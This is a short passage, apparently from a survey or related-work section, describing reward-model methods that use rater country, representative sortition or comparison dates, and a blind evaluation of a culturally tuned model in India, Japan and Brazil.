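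Other methods use information about who gave the preferences, or when, instead of preparing for the worst case. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each country, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trains on preferences from raters chosen to represent the public. To account for tastes that change over time, *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) uses the date of each comparison to estimate current preferences.

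*PLURAL* (2026) tested a model trained for cultural values by having people from the countries concerned compare it blind with the original model. The probability that a rater preferred the new model was 72% in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil it was 58%, which was not significantly different from chance.
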